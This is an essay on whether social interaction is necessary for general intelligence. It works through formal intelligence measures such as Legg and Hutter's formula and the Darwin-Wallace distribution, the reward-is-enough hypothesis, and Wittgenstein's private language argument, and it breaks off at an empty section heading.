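# Is social interaction fundamental to general intelligence, or one domain among many?

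## What is being asked when people ask whether intelligence is social?

People grow up among other people, learn most of what they know from them and devote much of their thinking to them. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what this implies for intelligence in general. Some hold that intelligence arises from interaction between minds, so an agent that never met another could not become generally intelligent. Others hold that an agent could become generally intelligent alone, and that dealing with other agents is one ability among many, like navigation or mathematics.

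Both positions have current defenders. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), published in *Science*, argued that intelligence is inherently social and plural. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) divided general intelligence into ten faculties, including social cognition. These views may not contradict each other, because "social" and "intelligence" each have several meanings.

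### The terms

General intelligence is the ability to achieve many different goals in many different environments. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend a recent version of this definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). Their examples of narrow systems include a chess program that could not find its way to city hall and a self-driving car that could not submit a valid chess move even with the board in view of its camera. A system is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments.

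On this account generality comes in degrees, since even a very simple system achieves some goals in some environments and no finite system achieves every goal in every environment. Generality also has many dimensions, and nobody has a way to weigh them that isn't arbitrary. A researcher could list every type of task, give each a weight and calculate that some system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another list with other weights would be about as plausible and might yield a very different number. Human intelligence is limited in its generality too, since people cannot detect electric fields in water and could carry out almost none of their plans in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar" and expect AI to remain "strange", far above people in some respects and prone to errors that few people would make.

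If they are right, whether a solitary agent could be generally intelligent depends on how one weights different goals. An agent that can build bridges and prove theorems but cannot tell when somebody is lying has a gap in its range, and whether that gap disqualifies it depends on how much weight one gives to detecting lies. One can still ask, without choosing any weights, which goals an agent would fail to reach because it had no contact with others, and whether all of those goals involve others.

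An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person looking for her keys. Its environment is everything outside it that it observes and acts on, including any other agents. A driver's environment, for example, includes the road, the rain and the other drivers. An empty environment is one with no other agents in it, however rich it is otherwise. Social learning is learning from what others do, say or leave behind, so it can happen even in an empty environment. Someone reading alone in an abandoned library is still learning from other people.

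A domain is a class of problems that share a structure and draw on the same specific knowledge or skills. Coastal navigation is a domain because tide tables help with many of its problems but few others.

Social interaction is an exchange in which two or more agents respond to each other's actions, as when two people haggle over a rug. Someone watching the hagglers from across the street is not interacting with them, though watching may take just as much understanding of people. In *Beyond 'Interaction'*, Schönherr and Westra argue that researchers on social cognition use the word "interaction" in a way that leads to serious confusion, particularly when they call for "interactive" experiments in place of observational ones.

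Social intelligence is the ability to understand other agents and deal with them effectively. Burnell and colleagues count reading faces and tones of voice, cooperating, negotiating, persuading and deceiving as parts of it. Theory of mind, another part, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) give an everyday test of it in *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is she likely to know about the mould? Answering "no" requires distinguishing what is true from what Mary is in a position to know.

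### Four claims in one phrase

Somebody who calls intelligence social may mean any of four things.

The conceptual claim is that nothing could count as a mind without other minds, much as nobody could be a creditor without debtors. The developmental claim is that minds cannot develop without social contact. The evolutionary claim is that intelligence evolved because animals had to deal with one another. The more modest practical claim is that other agents make learning faster or richer.

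Imagine a woman who grows up in a town and is shipwrecked alone on an island at thirty. She builds a shelter, works out the tides and learns by trial which berries make her ill. Nearly everyone would grant that she is still intelligent. But her case refutes only the idea that intelligence needs constant company, which hardly anybody defends. It is consistent with all four claims, since she had parents and teachers, her ancestors lived in groups, and a companion who knew the berries could have kept her from getting ill.

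Distinguishing the developmental claim from the conceptual one requires a different story. If an infant grew up alone on the island, fed by a machine, and never learned to plan or reason, the developmental claim would be true of human beings. The conceptual claim would not follow, since infants also need warmth and sleep, and neither is part of what it is to have a mind. If a freak accident assembled a robot on the beach that could do everything the woman can do, and the robot could think, the conceptual claim would be false, even if every human infant needs company.

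The evolutionary claim concerns events long before the woman was born. Her ancestors may have evolved large brains by outwitting rivals and still have left descendants who would mature well alone. Or large brains may have evolved for finding food, and children may still need teachers. The practical claim could be true even if the other three were false, because the companion who knows the berries would still be useful.

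The claims are not fully independent. If no mind can exist without other minds, then no mind can develop without them, so the conceptual claim implies a developmental one, though the reverse does not hold.

The claims also differ in scope. The conceptual claim covers every possible agent, including machines, and needs a philosophical argument. The developmental and evolutionary claims are usually about actual animals, and machines have no infancy or ancestors in the relevant sense. We can therefore infer little about what an engineer could build from evidence about children or apes alone.

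People tend to mix these claims together in conversation. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports a talk by the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Science* article. He traced the growth of the human brain to the time when people banded together in societies, which is an evolutionary claim. He then said that individual humans are not very smart, and that only groups of them transplant organs or go to the moon, which is a claim about what groups can do. This second claim may well be true, but a surgeon who could not have invented surgery alone is still generally intelligent, so the claim leaves open whether an individual needs others to be intelligent at all.

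### The case for "inherently social"

Paquette (2020), in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, states one of the strongest versions of the social view. He writes that intelligence emerges from social interactions, and that it is a mistake to see those interactions as a result of intelligence. He gives two reasons, one about knowledge and one about uncertainty.

The argument about knowledge begins with words, which have no intrinsic meaning. A reader who cannot link the characters in a Chinese book to anything she already knows will learn nothing from it until someone who knows their agreed meanings tells her. Paquette extends this to objects, suggesting that a system cannot understand a chair if it has never seen a human being and has no notion of legs and a torso, or a fork if it does not know that people eat. He concludes that a child can acquire the first knowledge it needs to interpret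 the world only through social interaction, and that no system can acquire knowledge just by crawling through a lot of data.

He argues that, under uncertainty, agents find out what is probable by competing, collaborating and coming into conflict. People argue, see what happens and revise their beliefs. He says neurons do something similar, as do the conflicting thoughts within one mind.

Paquette defines an agent as anything that can interact with other agents, counts cells and neurons as agents, and calls an interaction social whenever one agent influences another. By these definitions, every brain is social because its neurons influence one another. That includes the brain of the woman on the island, and it would include the brain of a creature that had never met another. The thesis that intelligence is social is then true, but it no longer conflicts with the view that a solitary agent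 could be generally intelligent.

A similar response applies to the *Science* article. Evans and colleagues point to findings that advanced AI models internally simulate exchanges among several agents, a kind of "society of thought", and reason more accurately as a result. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* ends with the sentence "No mind is an island", but a mind that simulates a society internally could still reason in isolation from other minds. The article's other main proposal is that progress in AI will depend on well-designed institutions in which people and machines work together. This proposal does concern separate agents, and it is closest to the practical claim.

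Paquette's argument about words and forks also concerns other people, and it needs a separate answer. It is a good argument that a system with no human contact would not arrive at a human interpretation of the world. But the woman on the island does not need to know what a fork is for to work out the tides, and neither would a creature that had never seen one. Paquette accepts that agents can discover knowledge as well as receive it, but says that without teaching this would happen much more slowly, if at all. The practical claim is that discovery would be much slower, and the developmental claim is that it would not happen. The argument from the meaning of words does not show which is right.

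His remark about data has held up less well. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a language model that learned chiefly from text, nine points out of ten for general knowledge and all ten for reading and writing. A defender of the social view can reply that the model still learned from people, because people wrote the text. But that reply replaces the claim that intelligence requires interaction with the weaker claim that it requires social learning.

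### Is the social one thing?

A different view comes from psychologists who study how people act together. In a set of slides titled *Does Eve need Adam?*, Butterfill, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, replies to one of them, Guenther Knoblich, and quotes three of his slogans: that the main purpose of human perception, action and cognition is to support social interaction; that "the social is not a specific knowledge domain within individual minds"; and that the social is the key to understanding how individual minds work.

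Butterfill questions whether the social influences on cognition form a single category. Loneliness undermines cognitive abilities, a language's colour terms affect how its speakers perceive colours, and television can harm performance at school. These influences are all social in some sense, but they seem to have almost nothing else in common. If "the social" is only a label for such a mixed collection, it can hardly explain anything.

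He therefore narrows the field to interactions with four features. First, their goals may be new and may never recur. Second, the partners have made no prior arrangement, yet may have to time their movements exactly. Third, each perceives or believes that the other is involved in the task, not just present. Fourth, this perception or belief affects how each performs, even if neither intends or notices the effect. Two neighbours getting a sofa round a bend in the stairs fit this description, but a child watching television does not.

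Butterfill offers a precise account of interactions of this kind using the idea of a shared task representation. A person has one when she represents the rules for both her own part in a task and her partner's, in a form that disposes her to act on them. A passenger who presses a foot to the floor when the driver ought to brake is perhaps a familiar example. It follows that cognition is social in two senses. First, the mechanisms that plan a person's own actions also predict other people's, without distinguishing between the two. Second, to carry out her own part, she must therefore be able to tell it from her partner's and keep herself from acting out the partner's part.

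This is far more specific than the slogans, and it bears on only one of them. If planning and predicting others use the same machinery, then dealing with people is not a self-contained store of knowledge, which gives some support to the slogan about domains. But it implies nothing about the main purpose of cognition, and it doesn't show that a mind needs company, since the woman on the island still has the same machinery and can use it to plan her shelter well enough.

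### The rival view

The opposing position also combines three claims that could be true or false independently. The first is that general intelligence does not require other minds. One version of this claim is the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that an agent learning to maximise reward in a rich enough environment will acquire all the abilities of intelligence. The second is that social interaction is a domain with its own skills. The third is a concession that learning among others is still richer than learning in an empty environment.

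Someone could accept that general intelligence does not require other minds but still deny that social interaction is a domain. They might think that other agents are just complicated objects, which a good general learner needs no special skill to handle. Butterfill's shared machinery would give them a different reason.

Recent attempts to measure progress towards AGI show how unsettled the idea of a social domain is, even among researchers who treat social ability as one item on a list. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties, among them perception, memory and reasoning, and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, in which the basic faculties work together. Learning by watching others appears separately, as one of six kinds of learning. A system that lagged behind people in social cognition would, in their view, fall short of the generality of human intelligence.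 Hendrycks and colleagues also have ten components, and none of them is social. Theory of mind comes under reasoning and is worth 2% of the total, so a system that failed every question like the one about Mary and passed everything else would score 98%. (It would still not count as AGI, for which they require 100%.)

The gap between the two schemes is a fair illustration of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about weights. Both schemes also use human adults as their standard, and human adults live among other people. The presence of social ability in a list of human abilities is not evidence that a solitary agent would lack the other abilities.

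Both sides accept the practical claim that social interaction enriches learning. Researchers at DeepMind have argued that artificial agents become more general by competing and cooperating, and one can fully accept this argument while denying that other minds are necessary for general intelligence.

The remaining disagreement is about tasks that involve no other agents. Suppose two equally able learners, one raised in company and the other alone, are both asked to predict tides, build shelters and prove theorems. Anyone who thinks general intelligence is impossible without others should expect the solitary learner to fail at most of these tasks, however long it has had. On the rival view, it would lag, perhaps by a great deal, but could catch up given time. Its lasting weakness would be in bargaining and spotting lies, at least until it met other agents. The comparison is fair only if the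 two environments are equally rich in every respect except company, because a learner raised in a bare room would lack much more than other minds.

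## Could an agent be generally intelligent in a world with no other minds?

Anyone who thinks a solitary learner could become generally intelligent needs a definition of general intelligence that such a learner could meet. Legg and Hutter (2007) offer a precise one in *Universal Intelligence*. They reviewed psychologists' definitions and found that most describe an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it does not fully know. They reduced this to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, and then wrote it as a formula.

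### A formula with no symbol for other agents

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, and π is the agent. Formally, an agent is a rule that takes its history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the probability of each action it could take next. An environment, μ, is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each observation and reward that could come next. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward is at most 1, so V is never more than 1. Goals have no symbol of their own because each environment sets the goal through what it rewards.

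K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print it, whereas a trillion random digits typically have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Each environment gets a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. The Σ denotes adding up weight times reward over every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate.

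Some choice of weights is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight and add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. People who have to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58. On this view, an agent that expects simple patterns is being sensible, and a measure of intelligence ought to reward it for that on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

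No symbol in the formula stands for another agent. If an environment contains a rival or a teacher, their behaviour is part of the rule μ, like the weather, though some researchers dispute this treatment. The formula also doesn't include an agent's upbringing. It measures how well an agent would do in each environment, including those it will never enter. The woman shipwrecked on the island has a V for haggling in a bazaar even if she is never rescued, and that V would be the same if she had been born with the skill rather than learning it.

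Two toy environments in the paper illustrate what the measure rewards. In one, the agent can move up or down and earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one. An agent that can't remember its last action cannot exploit this. In the other, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will rest at the bottom. Neither environment contains other agents, yet doing well requires memory in the first and planning in the second.

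The paper also gives the opposite example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which would get a very low score because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards. Chess involves an opponent, so a program that excels in one social environment ranks below a mediocre learner that can do a little in almost any environment.

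AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones, updates those probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. It does this without parents or teachers. Anyone who accepts the definition must therefore reject the claim that general intelligence is conceptually impossible without other minds.

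We can infer much less from AIXI about the developmental claim, because nobody can build it. No computer can calculate K exactly, and AIXI would also have to consider every possible future. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, add that even a practical test based on the measure is not straightforward, since a computer can only approach the true value in the limit. An agent with unlimited computing power can do without teachers, but an agent with a brain or a data centre might still need them.

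### How much should other agents count?

Suppose there were only four environments. Three contain no other minds: a game of guessing coin tosses, the slide, and a tidal shore where the agent must build a shelter. The fourth is a market where the agent must make its living by haggling. Their complexities are 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits, which are invented numbers and far too small to be realistic, and perfect play earns a total reward of 1 in each. An agent that plays perfectly in the first three and earns nothing in the fourth would score as follows.

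| Environment | K | Weight | Reward earned | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game (empty) | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Slide (empty) | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Shore (empty) | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| Market (social) | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.46875 | | 0.4375 |

The agent earns 0.4375 out of a possible 0.46875, or about 93%, so its helplessness among people hardly affects its score. But if the market had half of the total weight, the same agent, with the same abilities, would earn 50%, and we might well hesitate to call it generally intelligent.

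A reward of zero is also a harsh assumption, because V covers the agent's whole stay in the market, including whatever it learns there. If the agent were cheated for a while, caught on and ended up with a reward of 0.6, it would score about 97% under the first weighting and 80% under the second. The score therefore depends heavily on whether a solitary agent could learn social skills after meeting others, which no formula can determine.

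Legg and Hutter cannot claim that their weights are the only natural ones, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Switching machines changes every K by no more than a fixed number of bits. That is negligible for long programs, but each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. If the market took 1 bit on another machine and the empty environments stayed as they were, the market's weight would be sixteen times larger and the agent's share would fall from 93% to about 47%. Legg and Hutter admit that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, and that they know of no elegant solution. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

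Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object to the weights for a different reason. They argue that if environments are generated at random, with simple ones favoured, the chance that any contains other agents or social interaction is "almost 0" on most reference machines. A program that describes a world and its inhabitants usually has to be longer than one that describes the world alone, and if each inhabitant adds 50 bits, each divides the weight by about a quadrillion. The "almost 0" estimate is a judgement, however, because nobody can compute K, and there may be short programs that describe a world in which agents evolve unaided. They write that using such weights might be like defining intelligence for agents on Mars.

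Their alternative is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, which weights environments by the agents that a process resembling co-evolution would put in them. Co-evolution is the process by which species shape one another's evolution, as insects and flowering plants have done. The process begins with a random base environment with room for m agents and fills it with random agents. Simpler environments and agents are more likely to be chosen, just as Legg and Hutter's weights favour simplicity. The agents then act and collect rewards between −1 and +1. After each step, any agent may die and be replaced by a new one, and agents with lower average rewards are more likely to die. From time to time, a new environment replaces the old one while the agents stay.

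At each step, an agent dies with probability d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where R is its average reward and δ and ε are small constants. If δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent with the best possible average has a 1% chance of dying at each step, and one with the worst has an 11% chance. About 90% of the first kind survive ten steps, compared with about 31% of the second. After many steps, the population consists largely of agents that do well among other agents that have also done well. An agent's intelligence is its performance in environments with populations like these.

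This makes social environments dominant by stipulation, because the definition puts m agents in every environment. If m = 1, the evaluated agent is alone and the distribution is close to Legg and Hutter's. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that a higher m, or more steps, gives a more social definition of intelligence. They also point out that some reference machine could in theory produce roughly the same weights as their distribution, so the dispute is about which weights to use in the same formula.

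In designing the Darwin-Wallace distribution, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues reject environments that imitate human life, because these would be useless for measuring anything far beyond human intelligence. Their agents all have the same body, need no human language and face arbitrary worlds, which change so that no agent can prosper by specialising in one of them. These details don't justify the natural objection that the distribution measures the kind of intelligence that suits a planet crowded with living things, and that a truly general agent should be able to cope with Mars as well.

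The reply does count against their main premise that intelligence is the result of millions of generations of interaction with other living beings. Even if this evolutionary claim is true of every intelligent creature on Earth, it describes where intelligence came from, and they use it to decide what should count as intelligence. One could as well argue that because flight evolved in animals that needed food and mates, a good measure of flight should give most of its weight to catching insects, although an aeroplane would do badly on such a measure.

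There is some evidence that intelligence tests without other agents miss something important. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, report that an early prototype of a universal intelligence test gave people and relatively simple learning programs similar scores. They suggest this may be because the test rarely involved other agents. The prototype's designers had also suspected that it put too little weight on building up knowledge step by step, a flaw unrelated to social interaction.

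Insa-Cabrera and colleagues then added other agents. Their world had nine cells and two moving objects, a good one that left positive rewards behind it and a bad one that left negative rewards. Alone in this world, three simple reinforcement learning programs slowly improved over 10,000 steps and came close to the score of a little over 0.5 earned by a hand-written rule that chases the good object. When they competed with that rule, an agent that could foresee the good object's next move, and an agent that moved at random, all three learners did about as badly as the random agent.

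Scores were bound to drop somewhat because the agents had to share the rewards. But the learners still scored below 0.02 after the researchers removed the two skilled rivals and left only the random agent. When the researchers removed the random agent too and allowed ten times as many steps, two of the learners scored close to 0.2 and the third about 0.1. The researchers attribute the low scores to the way the programs learn. Each program keeps a table of every situation it has been in, and every additional agent, skilled or not, multiplies the number of situations. The researchers guess that people would have managed, but they did not test any.

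This is evidence that adding agents makes a test harder, and perhaps better at distinguishing people from simple programs, but it is only weak evidence that the extra difficulty is social. An agent that moves at random has no intentions to read. A few rolling boulders would presumably have filled up the tables just as fast, so a busier environment with no other agents might have exposed the same weakness.

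### One reward in one rich environment

The measure scores finished agents, while the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about how an agent could come to score well. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward in an environment. For example, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the place. It must also bluff about where they are so that other squirrels don't steal them. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because in a complex environment it needs all of them to achieve the single goal of eating.

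Silver and colleagues extend this to general intelligence. Unlike Legg and Hutter, who test an agent in very many environments, they think one environment may be enough if it is as rich as the natural world, because a long life there involves a great variety of smaller goals. They also conjecture that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent in a rich environment would in practice develop general intelligence. They don't guarantee how quickly it would learn, and they accept that one could construct environments in which learning fails.

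Under the hypothesis, social intelligence arises in the same way as every other ability. If an environment has people or animals in it, an agent that can anticipate and influence them will collect more reward, so maximising reward will produce social intelligence. A solitary agent would not need social intelligence, so the hypothesis predicts that it would lack it, but does not predict that it would lack other abilities.

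Silver and colleagues come closest to discussing solitude when they consider which environment would produce the most intelligent behaviour. They say that the friends, foes, teachers, toys, tools and libraries a human brain encounters will shape its abilities, but that the emergence of intelligence "in some form" does not depend on their specifics. As an example, they note that humans acquire sophisticated abilities whatever their particular culture or education.

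People become intelligent in every culture, which shows that no particular culture is necessary. But they all grow up with other people, so the example does not show that they could become intelligent without friends, teachers or any culture at all. The general argument goes further, because it requires only an environment complex enough to demand a wide range of abilities. The example of human cultures has no bearing on whether an environment with no other minds could be that complex.

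A thought experiment in the same paper is more useful here. It describes an agent whose only reward is a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to classify pebbles, handle them, find its way to pebble beaches, store what it finds, understand waves and tides, use tools and vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, and invent new technology. Silver and colleagues also mention persuading people to help and building a corporation. Only those last two of the ten need anyone else, and the other eight still require some knowledge of geology, navigation and engineering.

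The actual systems they cite are much narrower, as they acknowledge. Programs that maximised their score in Atari games picked up aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control, and robots rewarded for successful grips learned to separate objects and track them as they moved. Neither the robots nor most of the Atari programs had to deal with anything much like another mind. AlphaZero, the most impressive example, did have an opponent, because it mastered Go and chess by playing against itself.

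### Learning with too little knowledge and too little time

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Pei Wang, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which suits mortal creatures better than Legg and Hutter's definition does. On Wang's account, an intelligent system has to cope with too little knowledge, time and computing power to work everything out. AIXI never runs out of computing power, so it would presumably not qualify, although it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

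Legg and Hutter had already objected to definitions of this kind, including an earlier version of Wang's. They argue that if limited resources are a fact of life, the definition need not mention them. If they are not, the definition gives the wrong answer, because it would be odd to deny that a machine is intelligent because it has unbelievable computing power. Nor would we think a rat with human-level abilities was more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

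The woman on the island is a good example of what Wang has in mind. She doesn't know which berries are poisonous, and she may starve before she has tried them all systematically, so she needs to learn from a few mouthfuls and act on a guess. A creature that had always been alone could be in the same position. Wang also holds that a definition of intelligence must not depend on properties specific to humans, including social ones. That rules out requiring human society, though someone could still argue that every mind needs a society of some kind.

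Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with much of this but think that Wang leaves out two kinds of intelligent agent. "Resilient Experts" have so much knowledge and so many fallback methods that they hardly ever run short. Bees, for instance, navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light and a record of their own movements, so they rarely lack what they need to find their way. "Fragile Geniuses" achieve remarkable things but cope badly when knowledge or resources are lacking. Crosby and Shevlin's example is a composer of dazzling symphonies who cannot reliably feed himself.

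Crosby and Shevlin describe most of us as Fragile Geniuses. Without our culture's knowledge and technology, we would struggle to find food, build a shelter or treat an injury. But that culture also lets people specialise and achieve things our neolithic ancestors could not have imagined, such as quantum mechanics. Crosby and Shevlin conclude that the complexity of the tasks a system can solve should count for more in the definition of intelligence.

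If they are right, a solitary agent looks less intelligent than it does on Wang's definition. It might adapt very well to its island and never come close to discovering quantum mechanics, because no human could do that from nothing in one lifetime. How much less intelligent it looks depends on its lifespan and memory. Humans pass on knowledge partly because they die. An agent that did not die could at least keep its own discoveries and build on them, though it would still have to make every discovery itself.

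But a person who inherits quantum mechanics does not get her ability to learn it from the same place, or at any rate Crosby and Shevlin do not claim that she does. Their point is that people who depend on culture can be intelligent all the same. It doesn't follow that an agent without culture cannot be. A bee is in fact one of their examples of an agent that we are inclined to call intelligent, and its navigation, as they describe it, relies on the sun and the landscape. (Bees do live in colonies, of course.)

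### Would an empty world demand enough?

The argument from reward depends entirely on the environment being demanding. One could object that a world with no other minds would soon stop being demanding. A solitary agent would find a routine that works, and since nobody would outwit it, undercut it or change what it had to do to succeed, it would have no reason to become more capable. Crosby and Shevlin call creatures that live like this, such as nematode worms and shellfish, "Resilient Idiots". These creatures thrive by simple means because their goals are simple and their surroundings are stable.

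Complexity alone is not enough to make intelligence useful in a world with no other minds. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. The world must therefore contain hard problems whose solutions would bring the agent more of what it wants. An agent that wanted only to be warm and fed might run out of such problems within a couple of years.

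But this follows from the agent's goals being modest, and goals can be demanding even without other minds. The pebble collector always wants more pebbles. Once it has cleared the beach, it can get more by learning about tides, and after that by learning to quarry. A world without other minds can also change. Droughts and injuries would disrupt the agent's routines, and a learner that wandered from the savannah to the Arctic would have to replace most of what it knew about finding food and building shelters.

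An agent alone in its world would also not run out of things to discover. Generations of physicists have studied the natural world without exhausting it, and most of what they study, from tides to the insides of stars, would exist without them. Mathematics is an even stronger example, because logicians have proved that no fixed set of consistent rules can settle every question about the whole numbers. An agent rewarded for each new theorem could therefore go on forever and would always have some use for a new idea. Legg and Hutter's measure reflects this because it sets no upper limit on the complexity of the environments it includes, whether or not they contain other agents.

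This answers the objection that an empty world could not require generality. A weaker objection remains, that an empty world might not lead a learner to it. Quantum mechanics would help the pebble collector gather many more pebbles, but between raking a beach and understanding atoms there are a great many steps that yield no extra pebbles. A rival who is always slightly better provides a next step of about the right size, and artificial agents that train alone do often stop improving. In nature, such steps exist only by luck. Silver and colleagues mention that a log fallen across a stream could give someone the idea of a bridge, but nature has no similar example to suggest calculus.

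Other agents don't guarantee continued progress either. According to Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, evolution in artificial life, where populations of simulated creatures compete, also stagnates eventually. Worlds with and without other agents may differ only in how fast intelligence develops and how much luck it takes. That would support the practical claim about company without changing the case for the stronger claims.

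### Is the conclusion built into the definitions?

A last objection comes from *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, which argues that definitions of AGI contain social, political and ethical assumptions and present choices about values as technical matters. If these definitions already treat intelligence as something an individual has on its own, it is unsurprising that a solitary agent can meet them.

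This happens in *Universal Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter start from several definitions, including one by the psychologist Robert Sternberg that refers to achieving what you want "within your sociocultural context". They drop that social clause when they extract what the definitions have in common. After settling on their own definition, they discuss one by Anne Anastasi, which refers to the abilities people need to survive and advance in a particular culture. They respond in one sentence that culture is naturally part of the agent's environment. They also call their measure objective, although it depends on a choice of reference machine and, as the market example shows, that choice can decide whether a loner passes.

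So the critics are right that the definitions are not neutral, but the assumptions built into them are fairly limited. The formula allows a solitary agent to be generally intelligent without implying that any real one will be. It could turn out that every agent built or raised alone scores very badly, even in environments with no other agents, and that only agents with teachers do well. The developmental claim would then be true even under the supposedly unsocial definition.

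The choice of weights matters less here than it did for the overall score. If social environments make up nine tenths of the total, a solitary agent that is useless in them will score no more than 10%, but it will still have built the shelter and predicted the tides. A critic who denies that it was thinking when it did so needs to argue that thinking requires other thinkers.

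## Does thinking require other thinkers?

Ibn Tufail's *Hayy Ibn Yaqzân*, a philosophical tale from twelfth-century Muslim Spain, describes a boy who grows up on an island with no other people. In one version of his birth, a princess sets her baby adrift to hide him from her jealous brother. In the other, he forms without parents in fermenting earth. In both, a roe deer that has lost her fawn hears him crying and suckles him.

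By about the age of seven, Hayy has noticed that other animals have horns, hooves and fur, while he is naked and always loses disputes over fruit. He makes a covering of leaves, plaits them in layers when they wither, and later wears the skin of a dead eagle. He also strips branches to make weapons, and concludes that his hands are better than the other animals' forefeet. When the roe dies, he is desperate to bring her back. He knows that he can't see when something covers his eyes, or hear with his fingers in his ears, so he searches her body for an obstruction he could remove. He goes on to work out a good deal about nature and the heavens, and finally concludes that there is a God, all without a teacher.

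The woman shipwrecked at thirty had parents and teachers, but Hayy had neither. If his story is possible, a mind doesn't need other human minds to exist. But Ibn Tufail gives Hayy a spirit that comes from God, and New Learning Online's *Ibn Tufayl on Knowledge from Experience and the Discovery of the Creator* notes that he holds the supreme being to be the deepest source of knowledge. The story therefore assumes that Hayy has the power to reason from the start, which is the point in dispute. Hayy also has animal company. The roe comes when he cries, and he learns the herd's calls well enough to ask the deer for help or tell them to come closer. There are no beasts of prey, so he can survive more mistakes than most children in a forest could.

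Someone who thinks that a solitary mind is inconceivable will object that Hayy's story only seems possible. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a similar doubt about a fairy tale in which a pot can see, hear and talk. He questioned whether the tale is simply false but makes sense, since we may have no clear idea of when we would say that a pot had talked. To show that Hayy's story has the same problem, the objector has to identify something that thinking requires and a solitary creature can't have. The usual candidate is the difference between being right and only seeming right to oneself.

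### The diary and the castaway

If someone is continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two, the next number should be 10, not 11. Beliefs can also be correct or incorrect. The belief that the cat is on the mat is incorrect if the cat is on the roof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) draws this parallel to explain why doubts about rules are also doubts about thoughts. If nobody could follow a rule alone, perhaps nobody could believe anything alone either.

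Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. Nobody else could understand the sign, because it refers to something that only he can know. He tries to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. Later he has a sensation and writes "S" again. If "S" means whatever he is having now, he can't be wrong, and "whatever is going to seem correct to me is correct". Wittgenstein concludes that we can't speak of correctness here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains why. If the diarist needs the present sensation to give "S" its meaning, he can't also use "S" to make a claim about it that might be false.

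The argument concerns a language that nobody else could understand. It doesn't rule out a secret code, which somebody could break, and it doesn't obviously rule out a language invented by Hayy. If he scratched the same mark on every tree with sweet fruit, a visitor could taste the fruit and work out what the mark meant. Wittgenstein introduces the topic by describing ordinary people who talk only to themselves, then contrasts them with the speaker of a private language.

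Philosophers have disagreed since 1954 about whether the argument extends to solitary speakers. Ayer (1954), in *Can there be a private language?*, considered a Robinson Crusoe shipwrecked before he had learned to speak. In Asaro's (1994) account of the example in *A Case for Private Language*, this Crusoe could develop a language for objects that anyone could observe, and it would be solitary only because nobody else happened to be there. Rhees (1954) took the opposite side in a paper with the same title as Ayer's. Norman Malcolm, in *Wittgenstein on Language and Rules*, describes two resulting camps. One holds that following a rule is a social practice, so it makes no sense to suppose that someone raised in complete isolation could do it. The other holds that following a rule requires only a regular way of acting, which a person could have even in isolation.

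### Plus and quus

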